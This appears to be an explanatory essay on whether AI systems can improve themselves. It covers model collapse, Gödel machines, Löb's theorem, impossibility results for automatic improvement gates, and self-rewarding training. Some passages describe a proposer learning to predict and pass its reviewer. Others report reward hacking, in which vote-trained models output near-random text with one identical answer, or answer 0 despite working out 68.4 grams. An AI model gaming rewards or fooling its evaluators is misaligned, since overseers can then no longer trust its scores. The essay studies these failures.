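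Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named the resulting decline "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity (roughly the number of words it was choosing between at each step) from 115 to 34. They then trained each new generation on text written by the one before. When they kept none of the original articles, later generations became noticeably worse and produced text that the first model would almost never have written. For example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10 percent of the original data, the decline was minor.

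That experiment replaced the old data in every round, which few developers would do on purpose. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with adding each generation's output to a dataset that kept the original data. In a linear regression model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, reaching 100 times the first model's error after 100 rounds. With accumulation, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first model's error. This is because the new data in round $i$ is only $1/i$ of the dataset and adds $1/i^2$ times the first model's error, and the sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ stays below that limit. They found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories and in models that generated molecules and images.

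Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues later proved in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that in some simple settings, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the accumulation result, because an error can stay bounded without shrinking. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues found that filtering the synthetic data through a verifier could prevent collapse, even if the verifier was imperfect. They tested this on two tasks, computing properties of matrices and summarising news.

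Most of these experiments test whether a model gets worse at imitating its original data. Avoiding collapse is therefore a much weaker achievement than self-improvement, because a model that imitated human writing perfectly for a thousand generations would avoid collapse without learning anything.

### When the outside signal vanishes

In the first version of his paper, from January 2026, Zenil tried to turn model collapse into a general argument against runaway self-improvement. In each round $t$, a share $\alpha_t$ of the training data comes from the true distribution $P$ and the rest from the current model $Q_t$. His central assumption was that $\alpha_t$ tends to zero, which he took to be a requirement of full autonomy. He concluded that the model would lose diversity and drift from the truth, so a lasting supply of outside data was "a permanent necessity". Training several models on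 one another's output would only slow the decline, because nothing would correct the errors they share.

The revised paper withdraws the claim that the outside share must stay above some fixed minimum, and points out that a system running without human help could still conduct experiments and submit its proofs to a checker. Even if nearly all its training text were synthetic, a single failed experiment could overturn what it had learned. The January theorem doesn't cover such a system, because it describes a learner that copies a mixture of real and generated data without rejecting bad candidates. The theorem also doesn't cover a system that keeps its old evidence. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulation experiments, the models do not collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

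Zenil had anticipated AlphaZero as an objection, replying in January that it depends on a perfect verifier, that open-ended subjects have none, and that a learned verifier would itself collapse. The first two points seem right, but they don't show that a learned verifier would collapse, because an imperfect verifier can still catch mistakes, just as an inaccurate dipstick can reveal a faulty petrol gauge.

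The revised paper adds an experiment on recursive loops, again with 48 hidden rules. Each loop starts with eight true digits of a sequence and adds one digit to its evidence in each of 14 cycles. The closed loop generates each new digit from its current best guess at the rule. A second loop receives a true digit from a random position. The third also receives a true digit, but selects the position where its leading candidate rules leave the digit most uncertain.

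| Source of each new digit | Final accuracy on the true sequence | Rules recovered exactly | Average cycles to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own best guess | 0.538 | 1 of 48 | 14.7 |
| The true rule, random position | 0.990 | 42 of 48 | 7.3 |
| The true rule, chosen position | 1.000 | 48 of 48 | 5.0 |

(The averages count an unrecovered rule as taking 15 cycles.)

The closed loop performed almost the same at the end as at the start, barely better than guessing. All three loops were consistent with all the evidence they had accepted, so a consistency check could not have distinguished a failing loop from a successful one.

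The experiment's design made the closed loop almost certain to fail, because the loop's own predictions could only confirm the rule that produced them. The experiment is more useful as a clear illustration of this problem than as evidence about large AI systems, which can also reason, search and run code. Zenil says it would count against his argument if a system that only imitates data, with no independent evaluation or equivalent way of building and testing explanations, kept making discoveries that outsiders could verify.

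### How much outside signal is enough

A little algebra shows why the fixed minimum had to go. If the model learns each mixture perfectly, the gap between it and the true distribution shrinks by a factor of $1 - \alpha_t$ in every round. After $t$ rounds, the part that remains is

$$\beta_t = (1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1}).$$

If the outside shares are $1/2, 1/3, 1/4$ and so on, only 1 percent of the original gap remains after 99 rounds, and it keeps shrinking. If the shares are $1/4, 1/9, 1/16$ and so on, about half of the gap never closes. The gap can therefore close even when the outside share tends to zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity, which they do in the first series but not in the second.

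Real training also introduces new errors in each round, and these change the answer. Suppose every round adds an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$ to the model's estimate of some average. If a constant share $\alpha$ of the data comes from outside, the total variance settles at $\sigma^2/(2\alpha - \alpha^2)$. That is about $5\sigma^2$ when $\alpha$ is 10 percent and about $50\sigma^2$ when it is 1 percent. If the share tends to zero while the new errors stay the same size, the variance grows without limit, much as the January paper claimed. Larger samples in each round would reduce the new errors, so even this simple model has no single minimum share. The share needed depends on how large the errors are and how much error is acceptable.

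Nobody appears to have established a minimum rate of outside information for real systems, and a percentage of training data may be the wrong measure. One counterexample from a proof checker can remove an error that a million ordinary sentences would not correct. The choice of question also matters. In Zenil's experiment, the loop that chose its questions needed about five true digits on average, while the loop with random questions needed about seven. Picking one rule out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits if each answer halves the possibilities, and the loops started with eight digits, so five was close to the best possible average. Once a loop has the right rule, it needs no more digits.

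A system that studies the world rather than one fixed rule would keep meeting new questions, so it would presumably need new observations for as long as it kept learning. But as it got better at choosing experiments, it might need fewer for each discovery. Zenil sees a possible source of positive feedback here, because a more capable learner can obtain better evidence. Even if the system could run its own experiments, it would still depend on the outside world. How much that slowed it down would depend partly on whether an experiment took a second of computing time or a year in a laboratory.

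## Whether a program can certify its own successor

A program could check a rewrite of its own code by testing it or by proving that it is an improvement. Testing can require new observations, but a proof needs only axioms and computing time. Proof therefore looks like the best hope for a system that has to check its own changes.

### How the Gödel machine rewrites itself

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that can rewrite almost any part of its software, but only after it proves that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which may perform poorly, and a second program that searches for proofs from several kinds of axioms.

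| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's memory | The instruction counter rises by one unless there is a jump |
| Reward | What actions cost and which inputs count as rewards | The input "11" adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | How the machine's surroundings can respond | The current input fully identifies the state of the environment |
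| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of text | The usual rules of probability |
| Initial state | What the memory contains at the start, including the software | Bits 7 to 9 start as 010 |
| Utility | What the machine should maximise | Expected total reward over the rest of its life |

The machine's software therefore includes a description of itself. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own code.

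The proof searcher runs short programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each one can write a candidate replacement for the machine's software and build a proof about it line by line. It can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording what part of the memory contains at that moment, so no invalid step can get in. The search succeeds when the last line of a proof has the form

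$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{don't switch at time } t_1),$$

where $u$ is the utility function. If there is still time before $t_1$, the machine commits to the switch and then hands control to the replacement, which can rewrite even the proof searcher.

The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, not calculate either one. Suppose a replacement would double the speed of part of the proof searcher and take a second to install. If the machine will run for years, it may be easy to prove the change worthwhile, even though nobody could calculate how much reward the machine will collect.

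Schmidhuber proves that if the machine can prove it should switch to a replacement, the switch is "globally optimal". Not switching means continuing to search, so the value of not switching already includes the value of any better replacement the machine might find later. If it were worth waiting a day for a better one, the machine could not prove that it should switch now. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the switch is optimal only with respect to the given utility function and axioms. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a switch to make.

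The search could also take a very long time. The machine divides its time among proof techniques according to a probability $P(w)$, which is lower for longer techniques. If a technique $w$ would find the proof in $f$ steps, the whole search takes at most about $f/P(w)$ steps. In a language with 16 instructions, a technique that is 50 instructions long might have a probability of $16^{-50}$, so the search could take up to about $10^{60}f$ steps. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in order of complexity because this factor does not change as problems get harder. The machine could rewrite its searcher to reduce the factor, but it would have to use the original searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

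A Gödel machine's programmer supplies its utility function, axioms and rules of inference, and the environment supplies observations and rewards while the machine runs. A proof can show what follows from these inputs, but it can't show that the utility function was a good one or that the hardware axioms describe the actual chip. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly argues that proofs about a goal in the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, and that even a calculation from past observations assumes the agent's memory is reliable. The Gödel machine doesn't need anyone to judge each rewrite because people have already put their judgements into its axioms.

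### Löb's theorem

The optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a machine with consistent axioms cannot prove that they are consistent, or that everything it proves is true.

Let $T$ be a consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic, and let $\Box\varphi$ stand for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ means "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". One might expect $T$ to prove this for every sentence $\varphi$, but by Löb's theorem,

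$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". For example, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves that $2+2=4$, then $2+2=4$", but only because it can prove that $2+2=4$ anyway.

The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that means "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". Arithmetic can express such sentences. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$.

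1. If $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves that it does, because it can check its own proofs. By the meaning of $\psi$, it then proves $\varphi$ as well. $T$ can follow this reasoning, so $T \vdash (\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$.
2. Combining this with the assumption gives $T \vdash (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$.
3. But $\Box\psi \to \varphi$ is exactly what $\psi$ means, so $T \vdash \psi$.
4. $T$ can check that proof, so $T \vdash \Box\psi$, and step 2 then gives $T \vdash \varphi$.

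If $\varphi$ is a falsehood such as $0=1$, then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ amounts to "$T$ is consistent". A system that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove that $0=1$, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Even if everything $T$ proves is true, $T$ can't prove this about itself.

### Why trust weakens with each generation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, showed why this matters for self-improvement. "Tiling" refers to properties that continue from one version of an agent to the next, like a repeating pattern of tiles. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes a later research project, says that a set of properties tiles if agents with those properties never modify themselves in ways that remove them.

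Suppose an agent has a goal $G$ and takes an action $b$ only if it can prove in $T$ that $b$ leads to $G$, written $T \vdash (b \to G)$. It is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will lead to $G$.

The agent knows how the successor works, so it can prove that if the successor takes action $b$, then $T$ proves $b \to G$. To conclude that $b$ really does lead to $G$, it needs one more step:

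$$\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G).$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this only if it already proves $b \to G$. The agent could try to prove $b \to G$ separately for every action the successor might take, but then it would have to do all the successor's reasoning in advance. It can't approve the successor in general, even though both reason in exactly the same way.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is harder than approving a single action because the agent must affirm the correctness of every judgement its successor might make. The paper mentions a simple workaround, in which the successor is forbidden to act and only helps the first agent find proofs. For a program that rewrites itself, the equivalent could be a limit on which parts of its code it may change. Either measure restores the agent's confidence in its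 successor by restricting what the agent can delegate.

The same difficulty arises for the Gödel machine when its proof depends on the soundness of proofs that its successor will find later. Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of a switch automatically covers every later self-modification that the switch affects. He is right, because the utility of switching includes all the later consequences, but this also means the machine may have to prove something about its successor's reasoning before it can switch.

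One solution is to give each successor a weaker proof system. $T_1$ is a base system $T_0$ plus the principle that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, $T_2$ extends $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{98}$. The hundredth successor uses $T_0$ and can't approve another by this method.

Starting higher in the sequence allows more generations, but still only finitely many. Mathematicians can extend the sequence beyond all the finite numbers, but any path back down it still ends after finitely many steps. How much this matters depends on what the successors have to prove and how many generations are needed. Even $T_0$ might be strong enough for most engineering, and a hundred generations could be plenty if the agent makes only large changes, but a process meant to continue indefinitely would still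 come to an end.

### Attempts to restore trust

Other proposals try to let every generation use the same system. *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, a post on a research forum, explains that the strongest of these proposals lead to inconsistency and some weaker ones lead to endless procrastination. Procrastination can arise when an agent must press a button once, on any day it likes. Today the agent proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job until tomorrow. Each successor reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button, even though each has proved that it will be pressed.

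The broader problem is Vingean reflection, named after the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge. If an agent could predict everything a smarter successor would do, the successor would not be smarter, so the agent has to trust the successor's decisions without knowing them. People trust their own later decisions in a similar way when they book a train and leave the choice of restaurant for later. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that standard decision theory can't easily describe such trust, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Such an agent could work out its future actions in advance. At the time, the positive results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any action that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

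The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did much of this work, introduced a study of Vingean reflection by its researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares in *New report* (2015). Like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, they studied agents that reason by formal proof. Formal proof makes the problem precise, but practical systems mostly act on uncertain evidence, so a natural question was whether probabilistic reasoning would help.

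*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The resulting program, a logical inductor, comes to trust its own future beliefs. Even if it now gives a sentence a low probability, it gives that sentence a probability of roughly 95 percent or more on the assumption that it will later put the probability above 95 percent.

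This trust also holds for self-referential sentences. One example is "the future program will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the future program gave it 0.4, the sentence would be true and the probability too low. If the program gave it 0.6, the sentence would be false and the probability too high. A proof system has to accept a sentence or not, but a logical inductor can give it a probability in between. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows that a logical inductor's probabilities for paradoxical sentences of this kind converge on the threshold, here 0.5.

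The guarantees of logical induction hold in the limit, so an agent can't use them to determine whether it has run long enough to rely on them. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Finally, the guarantees concern a program's trust in its own later beliefs, while a self-improving system would need to trust the actions of a program with different code.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he had not shown that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that choose actions to maximise expected utility. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated web page, one of these results requires the agent to know what its future self would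 judge best. In the page's attempt to allow for errors in that knowledge, the errors carry over into the final result without growing. They would still have to shrink to zero as the agent learned, which the page does not establish. If the page is right, the 2025 results avoid Löb's theorem but leave much of Vingean reflection unsolved, because the hard part is knowing a smarter successor's best choice.

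Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include self-referential sentences, and it proposes two weaker logics that remain consistent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification and requires only that a successor be approximately trustworthy over a limited number of steps. It acknowledges that a system built this way will fall short of the best possible result. This approach seems closest to how engineers treat software, but someone still has to decide how many steps to cover and how much error is acceptable.

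### Why no automatic gate is perfect

A self-improving program might avoid questions about its successor's reasoning by checking only whether the successor performs better. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, proves that no automatic gate can always determine even this correctly.

In this model, $p$ is the current program and $q$ is a proposed replacement. The gate is a program $V$ that always finishes and outputs $V(p,q)=1$ to accept the replacement or $0$ to reject it. A program's true score $J$ is 1 if the program, when given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

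Suppose that a sound and complete gate $V$ exists. Let $p$ be a program that always outputs 0, so $J(p)=0$. Now write a program $q$ that runs the gate on the pair $(p,q)$ and does the opposite of what the gate's verdict would imply:

$$q(0) = 1 - V(p,q).$$

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, lets a program refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. Therefore, no gate can be both sound and complete.

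The gate always gives the same verdict on the same pair, so $q$ always gives the same output, rather than behaving well until the gate accepts it and then turning bad. The gate also can't solve the problem by running $q$, because $q$ runs the gate on $q$, which would run $q$ again, and so on without end.

Moser and colleagues show that the problem remains even when a searcher only has to find one improvement instead of judging every candidate. They construct a list of proposals with a program like $q$ first and copies of $p$ everywhere else. If the searcher picks $q$, $q$ outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If it doesn't, $q$ is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher has missed it. The searcher fails even though it can read the code that generates the list.

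The proof uses a very simple score, but the argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what programs do. They add an explicit bad candidate, the extension to searching, and an account of which restrictions make guarantees possible again. They also checked the main theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

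### Random and hidden gates

Adding coin tosses to the gate doesn't get around this limit, even though $q$ could not predict the verdict. Suppose a coin-tossing gate always finishes and, on any given pair, gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. It can toss only a limited number of coins on that pair, so an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of tosses and accept the candidate if the gate accepts it in at least half of them. Since the gate is right in at least two thirds of the sequences, the program would always be right. It would therefore be a perfect gate without randomness, which can't exist.

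Keeping the gate's code secret doesn't make the gate perfect either, because the candidate that defeats it still exists even if no one can find it. Secrecy can stop a particular proposer from constructing that candidate, which may be all an engineer needs. But this protection tends to weaken, since each decision to accept or reject gives the proposer another clue to how the gate works. Reviewers' comments, which give reasons, reveal more. Moser and colleagues also consider gates with a memory, and find that for each state the gate can be in, some candidate defeats it in that state.

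Splitting the work among several AI agents makes no difference, because one program could simulate them all. If one model proposes changes and another reviews them, the proposer can learn to predict the reviewer's verdicts and design changes that will pass. Withholding all of the reviewer's feedback from the proposer would prevent this, but it would also keep the proposer from learning which of its ideas worked.

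### Guarantees within a time limit

The impossibility proof depends on programs having no limit on their running time. If a program's score counts only what it does within $T$ steps, and the gate tests at most $B$ proposals, the gate can run every proposal up to the time limit and pick one that beats the current program, if there is one. Generating proposals also needs a time limit, since the generator could run forever too. Moser and colleagues prove that, with these limits, the search always finishes, accepts only improvements and never misses one among the proposals it tests.

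This blocks the bad candidate $q$. To do the opposite of the gate's verdict, $q$ has to run the gate, which may have to run many proposals for up to $T$ steps each. The gate therefore takes longer than $T$ steps, so $q$ can't finish in time and scores zero. The limits can grow with the program, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts.

The guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, which is a proxy for the true score. Moser and colleagues show how far the two can diverge over several rounds. In their example, the correct answer to every task is 1. The true score counts every task a program eventually gets right, while the bounded score counts only those it gets right within the time limit.

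With ten tasks, the first program solves each one correctly but takes slightly too long. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but causes it to fail at another.

| Round | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
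| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The bounded score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. Each update meets the gate's standard, which doesn't distinguish a slow correct answer from a wrong one. The example involves no self-reference or attempt to deceive the gate. Every measurement is exact, so the mechanism also differs from statistical over-optimisation of a proxy, in which searching for high scores favours candidates whose scores are too high by luck or error.

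Whether the last program is worse than the first depends on whether its users can wait beyond the time limit. If they can't, the bounded score is the right criterion and the updates are real improvements. If they can, testing the programs again with a slightly longer limit easily reveals the loss, and Moser and colleagues recommend doing this from time to time. A similar sequence of programs with longer delays would escape any new limit, and it is unknown how fast the scores could diverge if the proposer learned when the longer tests took place.

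When a program interacts with the outside world, the gate needs both a time limit and an exact model of how the environment responds to each action in order to calculate the program's expected score exactly. Moser and colleagues extend their guarantee to such programs by assuming that the possible actions and observations are finite in number and that the gate can calculate every probability and reward. This works for a board game, but for a system that deals with people or laboratory equipment, somebody would have to supply the model and check that it matched reality.

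*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about general intelligence, which it defines by performance over a distribution of tasks. An agent with limited resources can measure its progress on the tasks it has tried, but it has no general procedure for certifying that it, or a modified successor, would do as well on tasks it has not seen.

### What the theorems leave possible

The worst-case results of Moser and colleagues rule out a gate that is right about every possible program, but progress does not require one. Programmers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, although no method could prove them about all programs. Schmidhuber had made a similar point about Rice's theorem in his paper on the Gödel machine. The theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, but a real machine will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

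This reply is less effective against Löb's theorem. An engineer can avoid strange programs like $q$ by restricting how the proposer writes code, but the successor in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument is an ordinary improved version of the agent that reasons the same way. Restricting the code to familiar designs therefore doesn't remove the obstacle, though relying on something other than proof may.

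A gate can also be sound if it doesn't have to be complete. A gate that rejects everything is trivially sound. The Gödel machine is a more useful example. It accepts a change only with a proof that the change is an improvement, so if its axioms are true, it never accepts a bad change. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind must miss infinitely many real improvements. To prove that $q$ is better than $p$, the gate has to prove that $p$ never outputs 1. If $p$ runs forever without producing output, watching it can't establish this, and no single reliable proof system can prove it for every such program. The gate could still accept infinitely many other improvements, so the theorem doesn't show how much progress the gate would prevent.

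Another option is to accept a small risk of error. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh evidence that is kept separate from the process that proposes changes. But small risks add up. If each of 100 useless changes has an independent 1 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. Wu and colleagues therefore set a limit on the total risk and divide it among all the tests. With a limit of 5 percent, the first test might allow a 2.5 percent chance of error, the next 1.25 percent, and so on, halving each time. The total stays below 5 percent however many tests follow.

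Under this schedule, the tenth test allows an error of about 0.005 percent, so later changes need much stronger evidence. The gate will therefore reject more real improvements or require more testing. A schedule that shrinks more slowly would reduce this problem but not remove it. The guarantee applies only to the objective somebody specified, and it requires each test to be valid given everything that happened before. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later program that rewrites its own code, also replaces proofs with tests but has no such guarantee.

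The theorems apply only to gates that are computer programs, so they don't cover a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues describe this as "a design lesson rather than a loophole". People can't always recognise an improvement, though. A person may overlook a flaw, or a proposer may learn what the person tends to approve, just as it can learn to predict an automatic reviewer. A person can still contribute something that the gate's program lacks, such as the knowledge that users would rather wait for a correct answer than get a wrong one quickly, but not by simply approving whatever the automatic reviewer recommends.

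## What happens when models learn from their own judgement

In many recent methods for training language models, the improver and the evaluator are the same model. It answers questions, scores its own answers and trains on the scores. Such training often produces large gains, at least for a while. This may seem surprising, because the model is checking itself, much as Vogel's driver used her petrol gauge to confirm that the gauge was accurate.

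### Why a model's own judgement can help

Checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but most could check that 89 and 97 do. Researchers call this the generation-verification gap. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues say in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) that it arises naturally in mathematics, games and tasks with a clear goal. A model with such a gap can write ten answers to a question, keep the ones it judges best and train on those.

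Not every model improves when it filters its answers through its own checks. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) measured the gain from this filtering, called the gap, on school maths problems. With one way of asking for a verdict, the relative gap in the Qwen-1.5 family was 7.46 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model but minus 6.09 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model, so the larger model's checks made its answers worse. When the larger model reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, its relative gap rose to 1.79 percent.

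*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation, called sharpening. A sharpened model more often produces answers that it already rates highly, where the rating could be the probability it gives to the whole answer. This can help because a model writes one word at a time and may never reach its highest-rated answer. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 60 percent and leads to ten equally likely answers, while another has a probability of 40 percent and leads to only one. A model that always chooses the likelier word will produce an answer with a probability of 6 percent and miss the one with 40 percent.

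A model can need a lot of computation to find the answer it rates highest, but training on that answer lets the model produce it straight away. As with an improved chess engine, the gain comes from computation rather than new information. Huang and Block's group describe models as having "hidden knowledge" in this sense, but this kind of training, called sharpening, brings it out only where a model's ratings track the quality of its answers.

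There is some evidence that models can often tell how well they are doing. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that language models' internal activity tracks whether their current attempt is going well. They also cite *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), in which a model got better at programming by training on its own output. The sampling procedure had cut off unlikely words, but nothing checked whether the programs worked.

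### What a majority vote can add

The simplest way for a model to judge its answers is to produce several and take the most common. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and each of $N$ independent attempts is right with probability $p$. For an odd number of attempts, the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

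With five attempts and $p = 0.6$, the chances of three, four and five right answers are about 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078. These add up to about 0.68, so voting raises accuracy from 60 to 68 percent. With $p = 0.4$, voting lowers accuracy from 40 to 32 percent. With 101 attempts, accuracy after voting is about 98 percent when $p = 0.6$ and 2 percent when $p = 0.4$.

Repeated samples from one model can be independent in the sense the formula requires, because each is a fresh random draw. But $p$ varies from question to question. If a model is right 60 percent of the time on half the questions in a test and 40 percent of the time on the rest, taking a majority vote over five samples leaves its average accuracy at exactly 50 percent.

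Voting works better when there are many possible answers, because the right one only has to be the most common. If a model solves a maths problem 30 percent of the time and its mistakes are scattered over dozens of different numbers, the right answer will usually win the vote. This may be one reason so many experiments on voting use maths problems.

Training on the votes makes their effect permanent. According to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), rewarding a model for giving its most likely answer to a question drives the probability of that answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. Accuracy would approach 100 percent on one of the two kinds of yes-or-no question above and zero on the other.

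### Revising an answer without feedback

Models can also try to improve their answers without any training. Jie Huang and others reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback largely failed to correct it and sometimes made their answers worse. According to Chen and colleagues, almost every newer system for revising answers uses an outside signal, such as the result of running the code or looking something up.

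Later work has narrowed the negative result. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that self-correction still has some value when a model reviews its work against explicit requirements it can check. A model can presumably spot a missing line in its sonnet more easily than a gap in its proof. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) studied nine models translating literature and found that revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. Faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently.

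*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested repeated self-revision in GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash on arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks. In each of 144 ten-round sequences, a model was given its last answer and told to improve it. Half of the sequences also included one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a fact, while the rest gave the model only its own text to work from.

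DeVilling measured informational change mainly by edit distance, the share of the text that differs from one round to the next. Without a check, edit distance fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. Accuracy on arithmetic and coding stayed the same or fell slightly, so the models were not simply settling on correct answers. In the sequences with a check, edit distance rose 28 percent, from 0.148 in the second round to 0.190 in the fourth, just after the check.

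Chen and colleagues treat this rise in edit distance as restored progress, but edit distance measures only how much the wording changed. The models rewrote more after receiving new information, and they could have done that without correcting anything. The accuracy result is better evidence that revising alone did not help. However, it comes from one independent researcher's work with small models released in 2024, so it is weak evidence about how well current models revise their work.

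### Training on self-assigned rewards

STaR (2022), an early method for training models on their own reasoning, relied on problems and answers supplied from outside. The model wrote out its reasoning for each problem, trained on the attempts that reached the known answers, and repeated the process. If it couldn't solve a problem, it was shown the answer and wrote reasoning that led to it.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained without an answer key. The model wrote responses and judged them, and its judgements supplied the reward for the next round of training. The scores were therefore internal, although the starting model had learned from a great deal of human writing. Chen and colleagues call it the first widely noticed example of a truly recursive training loop, because the model got better at both responding and judging. They also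 trace the characteristic weakness of such loops, that the responses and the scores can share the same bias, to this paper.

Shafayat and colleagues trained a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using majority votes among its own answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The problems came from outside the model, but the training never used the correct answers. The researchers repeated this with three sets of problems and tested the model on separate competition problems.

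At its best, the model trained on votes was about twice as accurate as the original. On two of the three problem sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with correct answers. On the third, a collection of over 17,000 harder problems called DAPO, it did about as well as that model at first, but its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. The model trained with correct answers continued to improve.

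During the collapse, the reward jumped to its maximum because the model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Identical answers always agree, so this is an optimal way to earn the reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a smaller model trained on science questions learned to answer 0. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in some water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward.

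Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse.

- They stopped training at the right moment, which they could identify from a set of problems with known answers that was 1 percent the size of DAPO.
- They took all the votes from the original model before training began, so that the model could not change its own targets.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This worked even when they chose the problems by how strongly the model's own votes agreed.

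Stopping early used outside answers, while the other two methods could work without them. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also saw sharp declines in three other Qwen models trained on majority votes. Training remained stable when it also used rephrased versions of the questions. A mistake that depends on a question's wording is presumably less likely to win the vote on both versions.

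### How confident mistakes reinforce themselves

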